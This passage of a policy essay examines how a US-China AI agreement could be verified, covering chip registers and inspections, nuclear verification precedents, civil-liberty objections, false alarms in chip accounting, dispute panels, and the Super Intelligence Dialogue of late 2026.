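Denying chips to a rival also depends on knowing where the chips are. Dodge and Hochberg want controls on chips that have already left the factory, and they acknowledge that current enforcement is poor, citing a Singapore case in which three men allegedly misrepresented where servers were going. If inspecting chips were impossible, their own policy would suffer too. Inspectors can count declared chips fairly well, but they count weights and talent badly. An export ban also gives the United States no right to visit a Chinese data centre, and it does nothing about chips that China makes itself.

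According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains the claim about inspections and ceilings, and the two authors edited it. The section gives little evidence for the claim beyond the examples of poor enforcement, though Claude's role in writing it doesn't make the claim wrong.

### The nuclear record

Baker's history of nuclear verification counters part of this critique. The strongest systems, which have no known major failures, each grew out of a weaker one. Inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

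Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited AI verification system that governments can expand quickly when they have the political will. Early experience would also show them whether they could tolerate the loss of secrecy. Baker's optimism depends on this preparation and on finding secure ways to check chips without exposing what they process.

The record shows that inspectors can detect violations by a hostile state, but not that states will comply or that anyone will act on a finding. Coe and Vaynman report that Britain and France both thought the intrusive inspections of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles had worked. The failure was in how governments used what they learned. Good verification also doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. Baker counts New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, among the strongest verification systems,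 but it expired in February 2026.

Baker also leaves open whether an AI treaty would be desirable and whether negotiations could fail for other reasons. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI, and that AI can change substantially during negotiations. These differences make an agreement harder to reach even if verification works.

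### Is a chip register mass surveillance?

Some critics object that counting threatens liberty. When the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several people called its chip rules "Orwellian" or a "global panopticon". The plan would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centres would also publish basic facts about their training runs. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely.

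Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register, inspectors visit, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. Doctors and patients find the system annoying, and it contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. AI chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a phone or laptop would not need a licence.

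Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the industry one of the most heavily regulated in the country. He concedes that a temporary tax on consumer hardware might be needed. He adds that the January 2026 export rule already imposes several comparable checks on chipmakers and their customers, and that Plan A's critics seem to have said nothing about that rule.

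The comparison with the Xanax rules works for a register of chips, which records companies' equipment rather than what citizens say or do. But a lack of protest against an earlier rule doesn't show that the rule was harmless. Alexander's reply also doesn't cover monitoring researchers, which raises separate questions of civil liberties. The remote halt has no equivalent in the Xanax rules and is a bigger concession than the paperwork, because it would let a foreign government stop a country's data centres.

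### Who decides, and what follows?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the rival may miss a violation but never gets a false alarm. A real count would produce many false alarms. Suppose a state cheats in 5 per cent of years, and its chip accounts show a suspicious gap in 80 per cent of the years when it cheats and 20 per cent of the years when it doesn't. Only about one gap in six would come from cheating. Punishing every gap would therefore usually mean punishing an honest state, but ignoring gaps would let most cheating pass.

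Someone therefore has to interpret the evidence. If each government judged for itself, they could disagree indefinitely about the same records. The IAEA's board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions. A joint secretariat could at least establish agreed facts. For sensitive technical disputes, Daley suggests a panel with security clearances or the trust of both sides, which would protect its methods but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. The panel's findings would resolve a dispute only if both sides trusted it.

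A government that reveals how it learned of a hidden data centre may lose its intelligence source, and Coe and Vaynman cite research suggesting that exposing a violation can also weaken other states' reasons to comply. But a panel that can't examine the evidence has to rely on the accuser's word.

Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and to use graduated responses, such as extra inspections or suspending each other's market access. Extra inspections suit an unexplained gap because they let an honest state clear itself. Refusing them could justify a stronger response, though Iraq shows that refusal doesn't prove guilt. The steps would have to be quick because the time left to respond can shrink considerably. Daley writes that the system has provided information but not a warning if inspectors discover a prohibited run only after someone has copied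 the model.

Governments may also prefer not to act. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published Dodge and Hochberg's article, argues in an August paper that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process. Agreed steps would make violations harder to overlook, but they can't force a government to start a dispute it would rather avoid.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

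The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not announced any plan to count its inputs. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that they also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

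In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established and the incident channel was being set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* relays a report that a summit in Shenzhen was meant to advance the dialogue.

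Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The summit may have served as the exchange due by November, but there seems to be no public account of a separate session of the dialogue.

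None of the official statements quoted in these reports mentions counting chips, researchers or weights. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology at a regional summit in Shenzhen that week. An incident channel and shared testing practices could give officials some practice exchanging sensitive information, but neither requires a state to reveal what it could build.

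Some people in the industry want more than this. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and urged AI researchers to leave the "default path". In 2025 he had co-written the proposal that governments track high-end chips as they track fissile material.
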